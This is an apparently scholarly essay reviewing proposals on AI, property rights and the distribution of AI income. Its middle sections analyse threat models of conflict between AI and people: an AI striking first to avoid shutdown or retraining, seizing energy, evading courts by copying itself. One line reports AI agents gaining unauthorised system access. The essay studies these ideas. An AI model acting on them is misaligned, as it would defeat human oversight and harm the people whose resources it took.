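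AI systems might all favour such an exception. Suppose, for example, that a field is worth 10 a year to its human owner, 95 to one AI system and 100 to another. If AI systems may rob each other, one gains 100 and the other loses 95, so together they gain only 5, minus whatever they lose by fighting. If they may rob only people, together they gain 100 and neither loses anything. Slepnev adds that they could get most of the remaining 5 by sharing improvements, which people cannot copy.

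Enclosure fits this argument well, although much of it happened through Acts of Parliament. Landowners dominated Parliament and could take away villagers' customary rights without endangering their own estates. But villagers who could prove a legal right to the common usually received some land in exchange, while those who had only used it by custom often received nothing. People with clear titles might therefore keep their property longer than those without if AI competes for it.

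Hanson's argument is stronger if AI systems differ greatly. An older system might use land more efficiently than people do, but less efficiently than the newest system by just as wide a margin. If the older system supported a rule that let efficient users take land from inefficient ones, it might lose its own land next. Slepnev's answer works only if older systems can adopt the improvements and keep their own goals. He concludes that the values of AI systems will determine future institutions, and that people should work on those values instead of trusting property rights.

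In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) starts with a model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than the strongest person and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything. This result assumes that the strong lose nothing by taking things and that the weak cannot join forces. People have usually protected their property by joining forces, through police and courts, so an AI only slightly stronger than the strongest person could not rob everyone.

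Gans then assumes that the AI starts with no strength and must spend resources to gain it. It keeps gaining strength as long as the next-strongest person owns more than it would cost to overpower them. Suppose people own 100 in total, spread evenly along a scale of strength from 0 to 1, and reaching strength s costs 80s². The AI stops at 0.625, after taking 62.5 and spending 31.25, and the strongest three eighths of people keep their property. If strength costs half as much, the AI takes everything. Secure computer systems and well-defended borders could therefore protect people even from an AI that respected no rules.

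Gans's main result is more hopeful. He considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Gans assumes that this AI can improve itself only by building other AI systems with specialised goals, and that it must build one whose goal is to gain power before it can take anything by force. Because that system would be stronger than its maker and might keep the resources for itself, the paperclip AI would choose not to build it and would trade for its materials instead. Property rules might then hold without outside enforcement, because they would protect the AI too.

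Gans admits that this argument fails if an AI can become more powerful without handing control to a successor with different goals. He also claims that people cannot be worse off if AI only trades with them. This is true of people who choose to trade, but others can still lose, like the labourer whom a richer buyer outbid for food.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents gained access to computer systems without permission. This suggests that current AI does not reliably respect a boundary when crossing it would help with a task.

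### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

Even an AI that does not respect property may prefer a deal to a destructive war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses bargaining theory to ask whether AI and people could reach one. He considers AI that is about as powerful as people and has different goals. Such AI could fight without having a government. AI systems might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, pooling their money, and paying for their own protection, or they might start a civil war in a weak state.

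People and AI would each find it hard to judge who would win a war between them. There has never been such a war, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chances in one from its test scores. Germs and poison gas might not harm it. Even its developers might be unable to predict its plans, because AI systems learn their own strategies and can behave differently in unfamiliar situations. This uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal if both sides made the same estimate of who would win. But Goldstein expects their estimates to differ, since they may analyse the same evidence differently and each has a reason to bluff. People may also be overconfident because they find it hard to believe that a machine could fight them.

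Goldstein also expects large and rapid shifts in power. AI has improved steadily as developers used more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI may increasingly help to improve AI. These are good reasons to expect AI to become stronger, but weaker evidence that it will do so suddenly. Goldstein notes that nobody can translate test scores into a chance of victory, so a sudden jump on a test may not mean an equally sudden jump in military strength.

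Some possible deals would themselves shift power, and the side that gained power could then demand more. An AI would become a little stronger if people let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepted an off-switch.

If war began, the two sides might be unable to limit it. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often settle on obvious limits, or "focal points", without discussing them, such as stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas. Each side usually has cities and civilians of its own to protect, which helps these limits hold. AI might have neither, and its data centres might be inside human cities, where they would be hard to attack without killing people.

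Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back in the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. People and AI would have no past wars or treaties with each other to base that judgement on, as human armies do.

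Human politics could add to the danger. Goldstein notes that some scholars think Argentina's rulers started the 1982 Falklands War to distract the public from problems at home. Leaders might find AI an even more convenient enemy if it had taken many people's jobs.

His proposals address these problems. Better tests, war games and research into how AI systems work could bring the two sides' estimates closer together. Limits on how fast AI improves, especially on AI improving AI, could prevent sudden shifts in power. People could create focal points by keeping military AI separate from civilian AI, or by giving AI a territory of its own, perhaps in Antarctica. They could also publish "price lists" that match each human city with a group of AI computers, so that both sides would know what the AI stood to lose by attacking that city.

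Some of the proposals work against each other. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, because they would find it harder to unite against people. But if they could not unite, none could make a promise for the rest, and people would have to negotiate with each one. He also suggests letting AI take part in democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight each other. That evidence comes from people, who cannot copy themselves, and if every copy of an AI had a vote, AI could soon outvote people.

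### Making trade better than attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib examine one of these proposals, trade, in more detail. They start from what they think would happen under present law. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at any time. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to do so, and the police would help if the AI resisted. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to attack first. In the table, an attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

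| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. People also do better by attacking, whatever the AI does, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

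Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers and say that only their order matters, but the order is also an assumption. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought in only 2,500, because the attack destroyed more or was more likely to fail, each side would do better not to attack as long as the other didn't. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

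Giving AI a right not to be deleted would help only to a limited extent. Suppose the law makes companies treat their AI better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, and people would need at least 3,000 to choose this arrangement over leaving the AI alone. Together they would need 4,000, which is more than the 3,999 available. People would also have a reason to withdraw the right later, because whatever it gave the AI would come from them.

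A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would fail too. If the AI broke it and won, there might be no court left to punish it and nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose smaller contracts that ordinary courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. The AI would need the right to own property, so that nobody could take its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Companies, which are also not people, already have these rights.

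Insecure property discourages trade. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it convicted, many of them Christians of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any merchant in Portugal. If people could confiscate an AI's earnings in the same way, the AI would have little reason to keep its side of a bargain.

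In Salib and Goldstein's example, each contract is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 contracts each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. They cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries, and a 1999 review in which studies linking trade with peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. This research covers only people, most of whom need roughly the same things and cannot easily do without each other.

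Adding up contracts in this way makes peace look safer than it is. Their model assumes that an AI that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In reality it could keep its earnings and attack as well, so only future trade gives it a reason to hold back. If v is the yearly value of trade to the AI and d is the rate at which it discounts the future, trade is better than attack when:

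v ÷ d > value of attacking

If attacking is worth 5,000 and the AI discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, trade must be worth more than 250 a year for the AI to prefer it. If the AI also sees a 20 per cent chance each year that people will turn on it, the effective discount rate is about 25 per cent, and trade must be worth more than about 1,250 a year. Even an endless series of contracts is not enough if the yearly value of trade divided by the effective discount rate is less than the value of attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would simply mean more contracts were necessary.

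Each side must also trust the other. An AI that is certain people are about to attack does better to fight than to hold back, however valuable trade is. The next table uses the same payoffs for attacking as before and shows how confident each side must be that the other will not attack.

| Value of continued trade to each side | Least chance that the other will keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
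| 6,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 20% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

When trade is worth only slightly more than attacking, a small suspicion can start a war. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while people can still control AI easily. People could make such an AI work for nothing, so granting it rights would mean giving something up, which would show that they were serious. Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that people could take the rights away if AI did something frightening. But the easier the rights are to take away, the less reason AI has to rely on them.

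In the model, laws can also do more than reflect who is strongest. Once trade is valuable enough, either peace or war can last without any change in each side's strength. A law could determine which one does by shaping what each side expects from the other, but only when neither side can win with small losses.

### Whether AI would need people, and courts could control it

The proposal depends on AI continuing to gain from trade with people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is better than people at every job. If it is short of chips, it may still pay people to look after its computers, to free computing time for finding primes. Like Smith's argument about the doctor, this depends on a shortage of chips being what limits the AI. If AI were short of energy instead, Salib and Goldstein write, it would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production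 for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, for example by building fusion reactors. In Korinek's model, however, machines multiply until they have used up any new supply. People could also sell AI land and materials, but Salib and Goldstein accept that these sales would end once AI had bought what it wanted.

Some gain from trade is also not enough to keep the peace. An AI that can only trade will hire a person whose work is worth more than the wage, but one that can attack will also consider what it could make from the person's land and energy. If a person's work is worth 10 a year to the AI after wages, and the AI could make 30 a year from the person's resources, it would gain from hiring them but gain more from robbing them. Farmers made a similar choice when they replaced horses with tractors.

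The losses from fighting would then have to deter the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, which might hurt AI much more than people. The system would deter only an AI that believed people would use it, and a false alarm could be very expensive.

The proposal also depends on courts. A court can fine an AI that owns property or bar it from signing contracts, and an AI that plans to keep trading has reason to obey. But an AI could copy itself and transfer its money to the copy before a judgment. The court would then have to decide whether to treat the original and the copy as one debtor or two, and Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems. They would not give AI a right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private. They also suggest requiring AI to keep records of how it uses computing power,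 and basing penalties on how much a violation helped it gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

Such rules would work only if people could detect violations and enforce judgments. If AI ran the police and advised the judges, as Kulveit and colleagues fear it might, it could weaken the courts without openly attacking them. Salib and Goldstein would ban AI from buying political influence, but a court that had already lost its independence could not enforce the ban.

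Salib and Goldstein admit that giving AI the rights could make things worse. An AI of moderate strength might trade peacefully for years, grow rich, and become so strong that it no longer needed or feared people. People would then face a war they could not win, instead of an earlier one they might have won. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is worth taking because, in their model, an early war is almost certain without the rights. If people could have kept the AI under control, the rights might have created the danger they were meant to prevent.

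### Property for AI and land for people

Salib and Goldstein want AI to own property so that it has a reason to keep the peace. In Korinek's model, property lets AI take over the land and energy that people live on, without any violence. A possible compromise is to let AI own money, software and chips, but not land or the energy people need for essentials. AI could still rent land from people and buy whatever energy was left over.

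This would protect the rent that people mainly live on in that model, but it would also give AI more to gain from war. The table uses the figures from the earlier example and assumes that AI wants to keep as many machines running as possible. The last column shows the chance of winning above which AI would do better on average by attacking, if it loses everything when defeated and the war does no damage.

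| Machine productivity | People's share of land and energy | Machines in peace | Machines if AI takes everything | Chance of winning at which attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All | 0.67 | 4 | 17% |
| 4 | Half | 2.18 | 4 | 55% |
| 100 | All | 24.7 | 100 | 25% |
| 100 | Half | 56.2 | 100 | 56% |

An AI that owns half of the land and energy has much more to lose than one that owns none, so it needs a better chance of winning before it attacks. If machines are only four times as productive as people, giving AI half leaves fewer people than there were before machines, but if machines are 100 times as productive, people can live well on the other half. It may therefore be safer to reserve as much land and energy as people need, with a generous margin, than to reserve all of it for them.

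Dividing resources between people and AI works only if people keep the resources they need, such as water as well as farmland, and if the division lasts. AI could use its share to become stronger and then demand more, as the Finns feared Stalin would do if they gave him their islands.

A ban on owning land would also be easy to get around. An AI could buy a company that owned land, sign a 99-year lease, or pay someone to hold the title. The ban would have to cover anyone who controlled the land and received its income. Energy would be harder to protect, because an AI that owns chips will want power to run them and can outbid households without owning a power station. The rule would need to reserve an amount of energy for people as well as restrict who may own power stations.

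Goldstein's idea of giving Antarctica to AI avoids part of the problem, since nobody farms there and people would give up little that they depend on. AI would have a clear border and something to lose. But people would find it harder to inspect what AI was building there.

### Two economies on one planet

If AI kept its own property and income, the planet would in effect have two economies. In the income equation that Growiec and colleagues use, the AI economy would receive the income from a share f of physical capital and a share g of AI services.

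Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital, including computers and robots, to become the scarcest input once AI can do all essential mental work. Nearly all income would then go to whoever controlled that capital, so f would matter much more than g. If AI controlled 30 per cent of the capital, people would receive about 70 per cent of total income, even if they owned every AI service. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's suggestion to pay AI with computing power, because people's share of income could shrink as AI accumulated computers, even if a rule kept it from owning land.

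People could still live well on a smaller share if both economies grew and people kept enough land, energy and machinery to supply themselves. But Growiec and colleagues' framework leaves out land and energy, so it cannot show whether a finite planet could support both economies.

People and AI would still share the air, the oceans and the climate even if property were divided perfectly. Suppose the AI economy built the fusion reactors that Salib and Goldstein hope for, and used energy equal to 1 per cent of what the Earth receives from the Sun, nearly 90 times what the world uses now. Almost all of it would end up as heat, about 3.4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which is close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That warming could destroy farmers' harvests even if AI never used their land.

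AI could avoid most of this extra heat by using solar power, but it would then need far more land or sea. Otherwise, the two sides would have to agree to limit their energy use. The faster-growing economy would gain more by breaking the agreement, and people would need to be able to measure AI's energy use and respond if AI broke the agreement.

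## Sharing the income from AI

People and companies own today's AI, so governments can share its income through ordinary taxes and laws, without bargaining with a machine. But some of these taxes would raise little revenue once human work had lost most of its value. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals by working out which inputs to production would earn the income as AI improves.

### Where the income goes as AI improves

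In their framework, income goes to physical capital (including chips and robots), human mental work and AI software. Production requires both machines and instructions from people or AI, so whichever is scarcer, the machines or the instructions, earns most of the income.

A simple version of their equations, with illustrative numbers, is:

Output = 2KS ÷ (K + S)

Capital's share of income = S ÷ (K + S)

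K is physical capital and S is all the mental work that people and AI do. People and AI split the rest of the income according to how much of that work each does. In the table, people always supply 100 units of mental work, and AI can do anything they can. The last two columns show what a 20 per cent tax on each kind of income would raise if nobody changed their behaviour to avoid it.

| Capital | AI work | Output | Capital's share | AI software's share | People's share | Tax on AI services | Tax on capital income |
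|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 300 | 160 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.8 | 26 |
| 200 | 3,900 | 381 | 95% | 4.6% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 99,900 | 1,980 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% | 3.9 | 392 |

AI software's share rises while AI takes over people's work, then falls because software is easy to copy. Once copies are plentiful, an extra one is worth little unless there is a free chip to run it on, whereas an extra chip can immediately run the best software. Between the second row and the last, output grows twelvefold, but revenue from the tax on AI services falls from 3 per cent of output to 0.2 per cent.

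Capital's share approaches 100 per cent only if software keeps improving fast enough for AI's mental work to outgrow the supply of chips and robots. Growiec and colleagues also assume that capital and mental work grow at the same rate in the long run, which in these equations would hold capital's share steady. Their conclusion also depends on each input earning roughly what it contributes, but a company with the only good model could charge much more. If some essential tasks always need people, AI software's share still dwindles, but human work keeps a lasting share.

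The next table compares the main schemes. The taxes would help people only if governments paid the revenue out, for example as a basic income, or spent it on things people need. Growiec and colleagues point out that using the revenue to subsidise AI would increase inequality.

| Scheme | Who pays | As human work loses value | How payers might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Whoever pays the tax behind it | More people need it, and wage taxes cannot fund it | Depends on the tax |
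| Universal basic capital | Companies' existing shareholders | Dividends grow with capital income | Move the company abroad |
| Capital, compute or robot tax | Owners of machines | Raises a growing share of output | Build or record profits abroad |
| Token tax | AI companies and their customers | Raises a growing share, then a shrinking one | Run a model privately |
| Consumption tax | Everyone who spends | Works while people do most of the spending | Reinvest instead of spending |
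| Land tax | Landowners | Raises more if AI drives up rents | Hardly possible |
| Energy tax | Data centres and households | Raises more if AI uses more energy | Build data centres abroad |

### The case for a token tax

Irwin and colleagues argue in a March 2026 position paper that research on token taxes should be a priority. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process and generate, and companies already charge for AI by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final customers, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt.

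A country such as Argentina can raise revenue by taxing the AI tokens that customers there use, even if it has no AI company or data centre of its own. An AI company can avoid other taxes by assigning its software to an affiliate in a low-tax country, or by running its models where data centres are taxed least, but it cannot move its customers out of Argentina.

Irwin and colleagues also think governments could check the companies' figures. The cloud providers that run the models would count tokens independently. If that failed, the government would charge for the average use of that kind of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. But researchers have not yet made the first two methods work, and a company could avoid the cloud providers by running a free model on its own computers. The rates would also have to vary, because the same sentence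 takes a different number of tokens in different languages and models.

Governments could tax computing operations instead, which might be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that if a model became twice as efficient, this tax would raise half as much, even though the model would replace as much human work and use as many tokens as before. However, the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so it would also raise half as much if competition halved the price, which is the problem Growiec and colleagues identify.

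The two papers disagree mainly about how long a token tax would be useful. Irwin and colleagues consider only the period when people still do most of the consuming. Growiec and colleagues accept that in the short run a token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI companies than own other capital. An earlier abstract of *Token Taxes* claimed that the tax could mitigate AI's economic risks, while the current version is mostly a call for research on it. A token tax could be a useful start for a country that has many AI users and little else to tax. But it would miss most of what AI produces, such as robot-built cars, and a broader sales tax would be needed to cover the rest.

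### Taxing spending, then AI's capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise:

Maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

The most a wage tax can raise depends on capital's share of output and on ε, which measures how much people cut their working hours when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives a third of output, a wage tax can raise at most 50 per cent of output. If capital receives 90 per cent, it can raise less than 10 per cent. American governments now raise about 25 per cent of output in tax, which no wage tax could match once labour's share fell below about 29 per cent.

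Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes to consumption. A constant consumption tax does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. It also taxes existing fortunes when their owners spend them. Replacing all American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent, which would be hard on poor people, who spend nearly everything they receive. An equal payment to everyone could more than compensate them. If one person spends $1,000 and another $19,000, they pay $375 and $7,125 in tax, and splitting the revenue equally gives each $3,750.

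But a consumption tax collects little from a billionaire who puts all her profits into new data centres, and it would collect nothing from AI systems that spent income on their own goals. For a stage when income is used in these ways, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI's capital directly. A higher rate raises more now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. With a common alternative assumption about how people value future consumption, and capital growing by 20 per cent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

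Suppose AI's capital is worth 1,000 and grows to 1,200 in the first year. A 4 per cent tax then raises 48 and an 11 per cent tax raises 132. The lower rate raises more per year only from the fifteenth year. People who cannot afford food cannot wait that long, and the model does not include the minimum income they need to survive. A government would therefore have to set the rate high enough to cover essentials before considering growth. The model also assumes that an AI that owned all the capital would pay its taxes.

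Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave taxes on chips and robots until that later stage, because such taxes discourage useful investment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews the case for taxing robots earlier, which begins with the possibility that tax systems already favour machines. If a worker earns 100 and the employer owes 30 in payroll tax, the employer will prefer an untaxed machine that costs 120, even though the worker could do the job with fewer resources. Cutting the payroll tax would also remove this bias, but the government would have to raise the lost revenue elsewhere.

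It might be best to subsidise AI for a time. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka model AI that raises manual workers' pay relative to mental workers' pay. The narrower pay gap makes redistribution easier, so the best policy in their model is to tax ordinary machines and subsidise AI. In a later survey, they add that taxing AI may become better once mental workers are the ones at a disadvantage.

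### Land and energy taxes

Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing its rent does not reduce the amount of land. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5 per cent of income goes to owners of natural resources. A government that taxed all of that income could pay each person less than a twentieth of average income. A land tax could support people only if AI greatly increased the share of income going to land, as Korinek's earlier models suggest it might. Assessors would also have to separate the value of land from the value of what its owners had built on it.

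Electricity use is easier to measure, but a tax on it would also fall on households. Suppose a region's households use an average of 900 kilowatt-hours a month each, and its data centres use another 600 per household. A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs the average household $45 and raises $75 per household in total. If the government shares the revenue equally, the average household gains $30, but a family that heats with electricity and uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours loses $25. If the data centres all leave, the average household gains nothing, because it gets back only the $45 it paid in tax.

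### Capital flight

The energy example shows why governments worry about capital leaving. Suppose a company can earn $10 million a year from a new data centre in either of two countries. The first taxes the profit at 20 per cent and the second at 5 per cent, so the company would keep $8 million in the first and $9.5 million in the second. It builds in the second unless doing so costs at least $1.5 million a year more. The first country then gets nothing from the data centre and has a reason to cut its own rate. If every government does the same, they all end up with low rates.

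A basic income is only as secure as the tax that funds it. Taxes on land, consumption and tokens are harder to avoid by moving abroad, because landowners cannot move their land and companies would have to give up customers to avoid the other two. With universal basic capital, a company might move abroad before it had to hand over any shares. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Garman to base companies' contributions on their sales in the country, so that a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

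Companies have less chance to keep income from the public when the public owns shares in them. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) observe in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that companies avoid tax in order to pay their shareholders more. If the public is a shareholder, it gets part of whatever tax they save.

### Basic income and rising prices

A basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. No country has adopted one permanently. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Yet $15,000 is slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone.

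The payment must also keep up with prices. Suppose essentials cost 500 a month, the basic income is 1,000, and average income is 4,000. The price of essentials then triples to 1,500, while average income rises by half to 6,000.

| How the payment changes | New payment | After buying essentials | Payment as a share of average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 1,000 | 500 short | 17% |
| It follows average income | 1,500 | Nothing left | 25% |
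| It follows the price of essentials | 3,000 | 1,500 left | 50% |

A payment tied to average income still covers essentials here, but only by luck, and it leaves nothing of the 500 the recipient used to have for everything else. If the price of essentials had quadrupled, the payment would have fallen 500 short. Tying the payment to the price of essentials protects the recipient fully, but doubles the share of average income that taxpayers must provide. A cheaper rule would triple only the 500 that pays for essentials and leave the other 500 unchanged, making the payment 2,000, or a third of average income.

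An ordinary price index could hide a steep rise in the price of essentials. Suppose essentials make up a fifth of the average household's spending, and their price triples while AI halves the price of everything else. The index would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, showing no inflation. A payment of 1,000 tied to the index would not increase, so someone with no other income whose essentials rose from 500 to 1,500 would be 500 short.

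America's Social Security system currently ties new retirees' starting pensions to wages, then raises those pensions with prices. If AI pushed wages down, new pensions could lag behind the economy. Later increases could also fall short if food and heating prices rose faster than the general price index.

Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to capital income. If capital's share of income doubled from 40 to 80 per cent in the example, capital income would triple and so would the payment. The payment would rise as much as the price of essentials only because of the numbers chosen, but recipients would still get a steady share of the fastest-growing income. If supply cannot grow, the government also has to make richer buyers use less, as with the labourers and the richer buyer.

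### Giving everyone a share of capital

Under Garman's version of universal basic capital, large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to citizens. Existing shareholders would pay for this. If a company with 80 shares gave the fund 20 new ones, each of their stakes would shrink by a fifth.

Dividends would grow as income moved from wages to capital, so the government would not need to adjust a payment every year. But the fund would have to keep acquiring shares in new companies. If it owned 20 per cent of today's companies and none of the new ones, its share of all capital would fall to 10 per cent once the new companies held half of it. Much of the new wealth may also be in companies the public cannot yet invest in. Dynan and colleagues cite figures showing that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from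 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax on generative AI companies, paid in shares. A government would have to decide which companies counted, which would be difficult once nearly every company used AI. Dividends from the shares could also fall if AI earned less than investors expected, and they would not automatically rise with the price of essentials.

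An equal distribution of shares might not last if people could sell them. As with land, people who needed cash would sell to richer investors, who could use their dividends to buy more. If 5 per cent of the remaining small owners sold each year, half would have sold within 14 years and nine tenths within 45. Growiec and colleagues would therefore make the holdings non-transferable. Dynan and colleagues point out that people might then not feel they owned anything.

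### What AI companies have proposed

AI companies have a financial interest in which scheme governments choose and when it begins. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers what the company calls "people-first" ideas. The most radical, according to Fortune (2026), is a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies. The plan also includes direct payments to citizens, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a starting point (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026).

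In 2025 Anthropic published a list of ideas for different levels of disruption, without necessarily endorsing them. They included taxes on automation and wealth funds that would give citizens stakes in AI revenues. Its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, links the government's response to three levels of unemployment, which Fortune (2026) reports as 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Fortune put the rate at the time at 4.3 per cent. At 10 per cent, Anthropic would prioritise more generous unemployment insurance. It considers basic income, wealth funds and shared equity only for the unprecedented level.

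Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a basic income might require a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Such a tax would probably cost Anthropic money, so the proposal isn't simply self-serving. But waiting for very high unemployment would let AI companies keep their profits in the meantime, and the unemployment rate may be a poor signal. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent, but unemployment rises by only two percentage points, from 4.3 to 6.3 per cent, because many people leave the labour force. The unemployment rate also excludes people who still have work but earn very little, even 50 cents an hour.

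Public ownership could also help the companies, because citizens who lived on AI dividends would lose income if their government restricted AI. Researchers may also have ties to the companies. Brookings discloses in its edition of *Public finance in the age of AI* that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations.

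### Countries that own little AI

An American basic income would give nothing to a call-centre worker in the Philippines who lost her job to an American AI company. Her own government could support her only if it had something to tax.

Suppose a country's output is 100, of which capital earns 60, workers 30 and AI services 10. Foreigners own half the capital and all the AI, so residents receive 60. Automation then doubles output to 200, with 190 going to capital, 2 to workers and 8 to AI services. If foreigners now own 90 per cent of the capital, residents receive only 21. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, it makes no difference to residents whether the other 179 goes to foreign shareholders or to an autonomous AI that spends it on chips. Inequality among residents may even fall while nearly all of them become poorer, because they have less capital income to share unequally.

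The government could tax foreigners' capital income before it left the country. A 20 per cent tax would raise about 34 and bring residents' income to 55, if none of the capital moved away. But if the machines were already abroad, the government would have no profits to tax. Residents would also need to export something to pay for AI services, and foreigners might no longer want the work residents used to sell.

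Irwin and colleagues' token tax would reach foreign AI companies through their sales, but it would raise little from poor customers, who buy little. If people in a country spent an average of $2 a month on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $2.40 per person a year, and they might pay part of it through higher prices. A fund based on local sales would also raise little from poor customers. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues hope that groups of countries could resist such threats together, as the European Union did when it passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

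A global basic income, which Growiec and colleagues also mention, would pay people regardless of how much AI they bought. The $5 trillion that could pay each American $15,000 a year would give everyone in the world about $600. That would be a large sum for the poorest people, but there is no world government to collect the money.

Larsen and colleagues propose that countries agree to cap the production of chips and robots and auction permits to make them. Each state would pay out its revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this charge harder to evade than a tax on profits because they would pay it before building anything. A country with no AI industry would receive money only if the agreement gave it some of the permits or revenue. It might be able to insist on a share, since the cap would fail if companies could build in a country that had not signed.

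Countries could also buy shares in foreign AI companies now. Growiec and colleagues leave income from investments abroad out of their framework, but it could replace some of the lost wages in a country without its own AI industry. The shares would be hard to afford, however. At a 5 per cent return, paying each resident $1,000 a year would require a fund of $20,000 per resident, more than the poorest countries produce per person in a decade.

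## Reserving essential inputs and protecting the rules

Income from a tax or a fund helps people only if it still buys what they need. Governments could also reserve some land and energy for people directly, starting with limits on land sales. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest such limits and write that if people could not transfer their land to AI, they would have a human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI.

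### Rights that people could not sell

Energy needs a different rule from land because a field can be used again after the harvest, while electricity is used up. Korinek and Stiglitz would therefore give people permanent rights to a regular supply of energy. Their alternative is an income that governments adjust to keep pace with land and energy prices.

Suppose a woman has a right to 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and the price rises from $0.10 to $1. If she uses 8 and sells the other 2, she has $2 a day for other things. An income that rose from $1 to $10 a day would leave her equally well off. But if the government took a year to raise the income, she could buy only 1 kilowatt-hour a day in the meantime.

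In this example, she sells electricity she doesn't need today and keeps her right to tomorrow's. Similarly, the owner of a field could rent it out for a season. A ban on permanent sales does much less harm if owners may still make short-term deals like these.

### Four designs and a cold winter

A government could reserve energy for people by giving them quotas that they cannot sell, giving households priority in shortages, capping the total that AI uses, or owning the power stations.

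Suppose a region's power stations can supply 130 units of electricity a day for most of the year but only 100 on the 15 coldest days. Households need 40 units every day. AI companies want 90 and earn $3 from each. They can outbid households, so without a rule, households get only 10 units on the cold days. Any rule that gives households 40 leaves AI companies 30 short on those days, which costs $1,350 a year in lost output. Capping AI companies at 60 units a day all year costs $32,850, because the cap also applies on the 350 days when there is enough for everyone.

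| Design | AI output lost per year | How companies could evade it | What the government must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsellable quota | $1,350, or more if people cannot sell what they don't use | Long contracts, or loans that people repay with their quota | Keep a register and cancel illegal deals |
| Household priority | $1,350 | Claim to be an essential user, or leave the grid and burn the same gas | Switch off large users within minutes |
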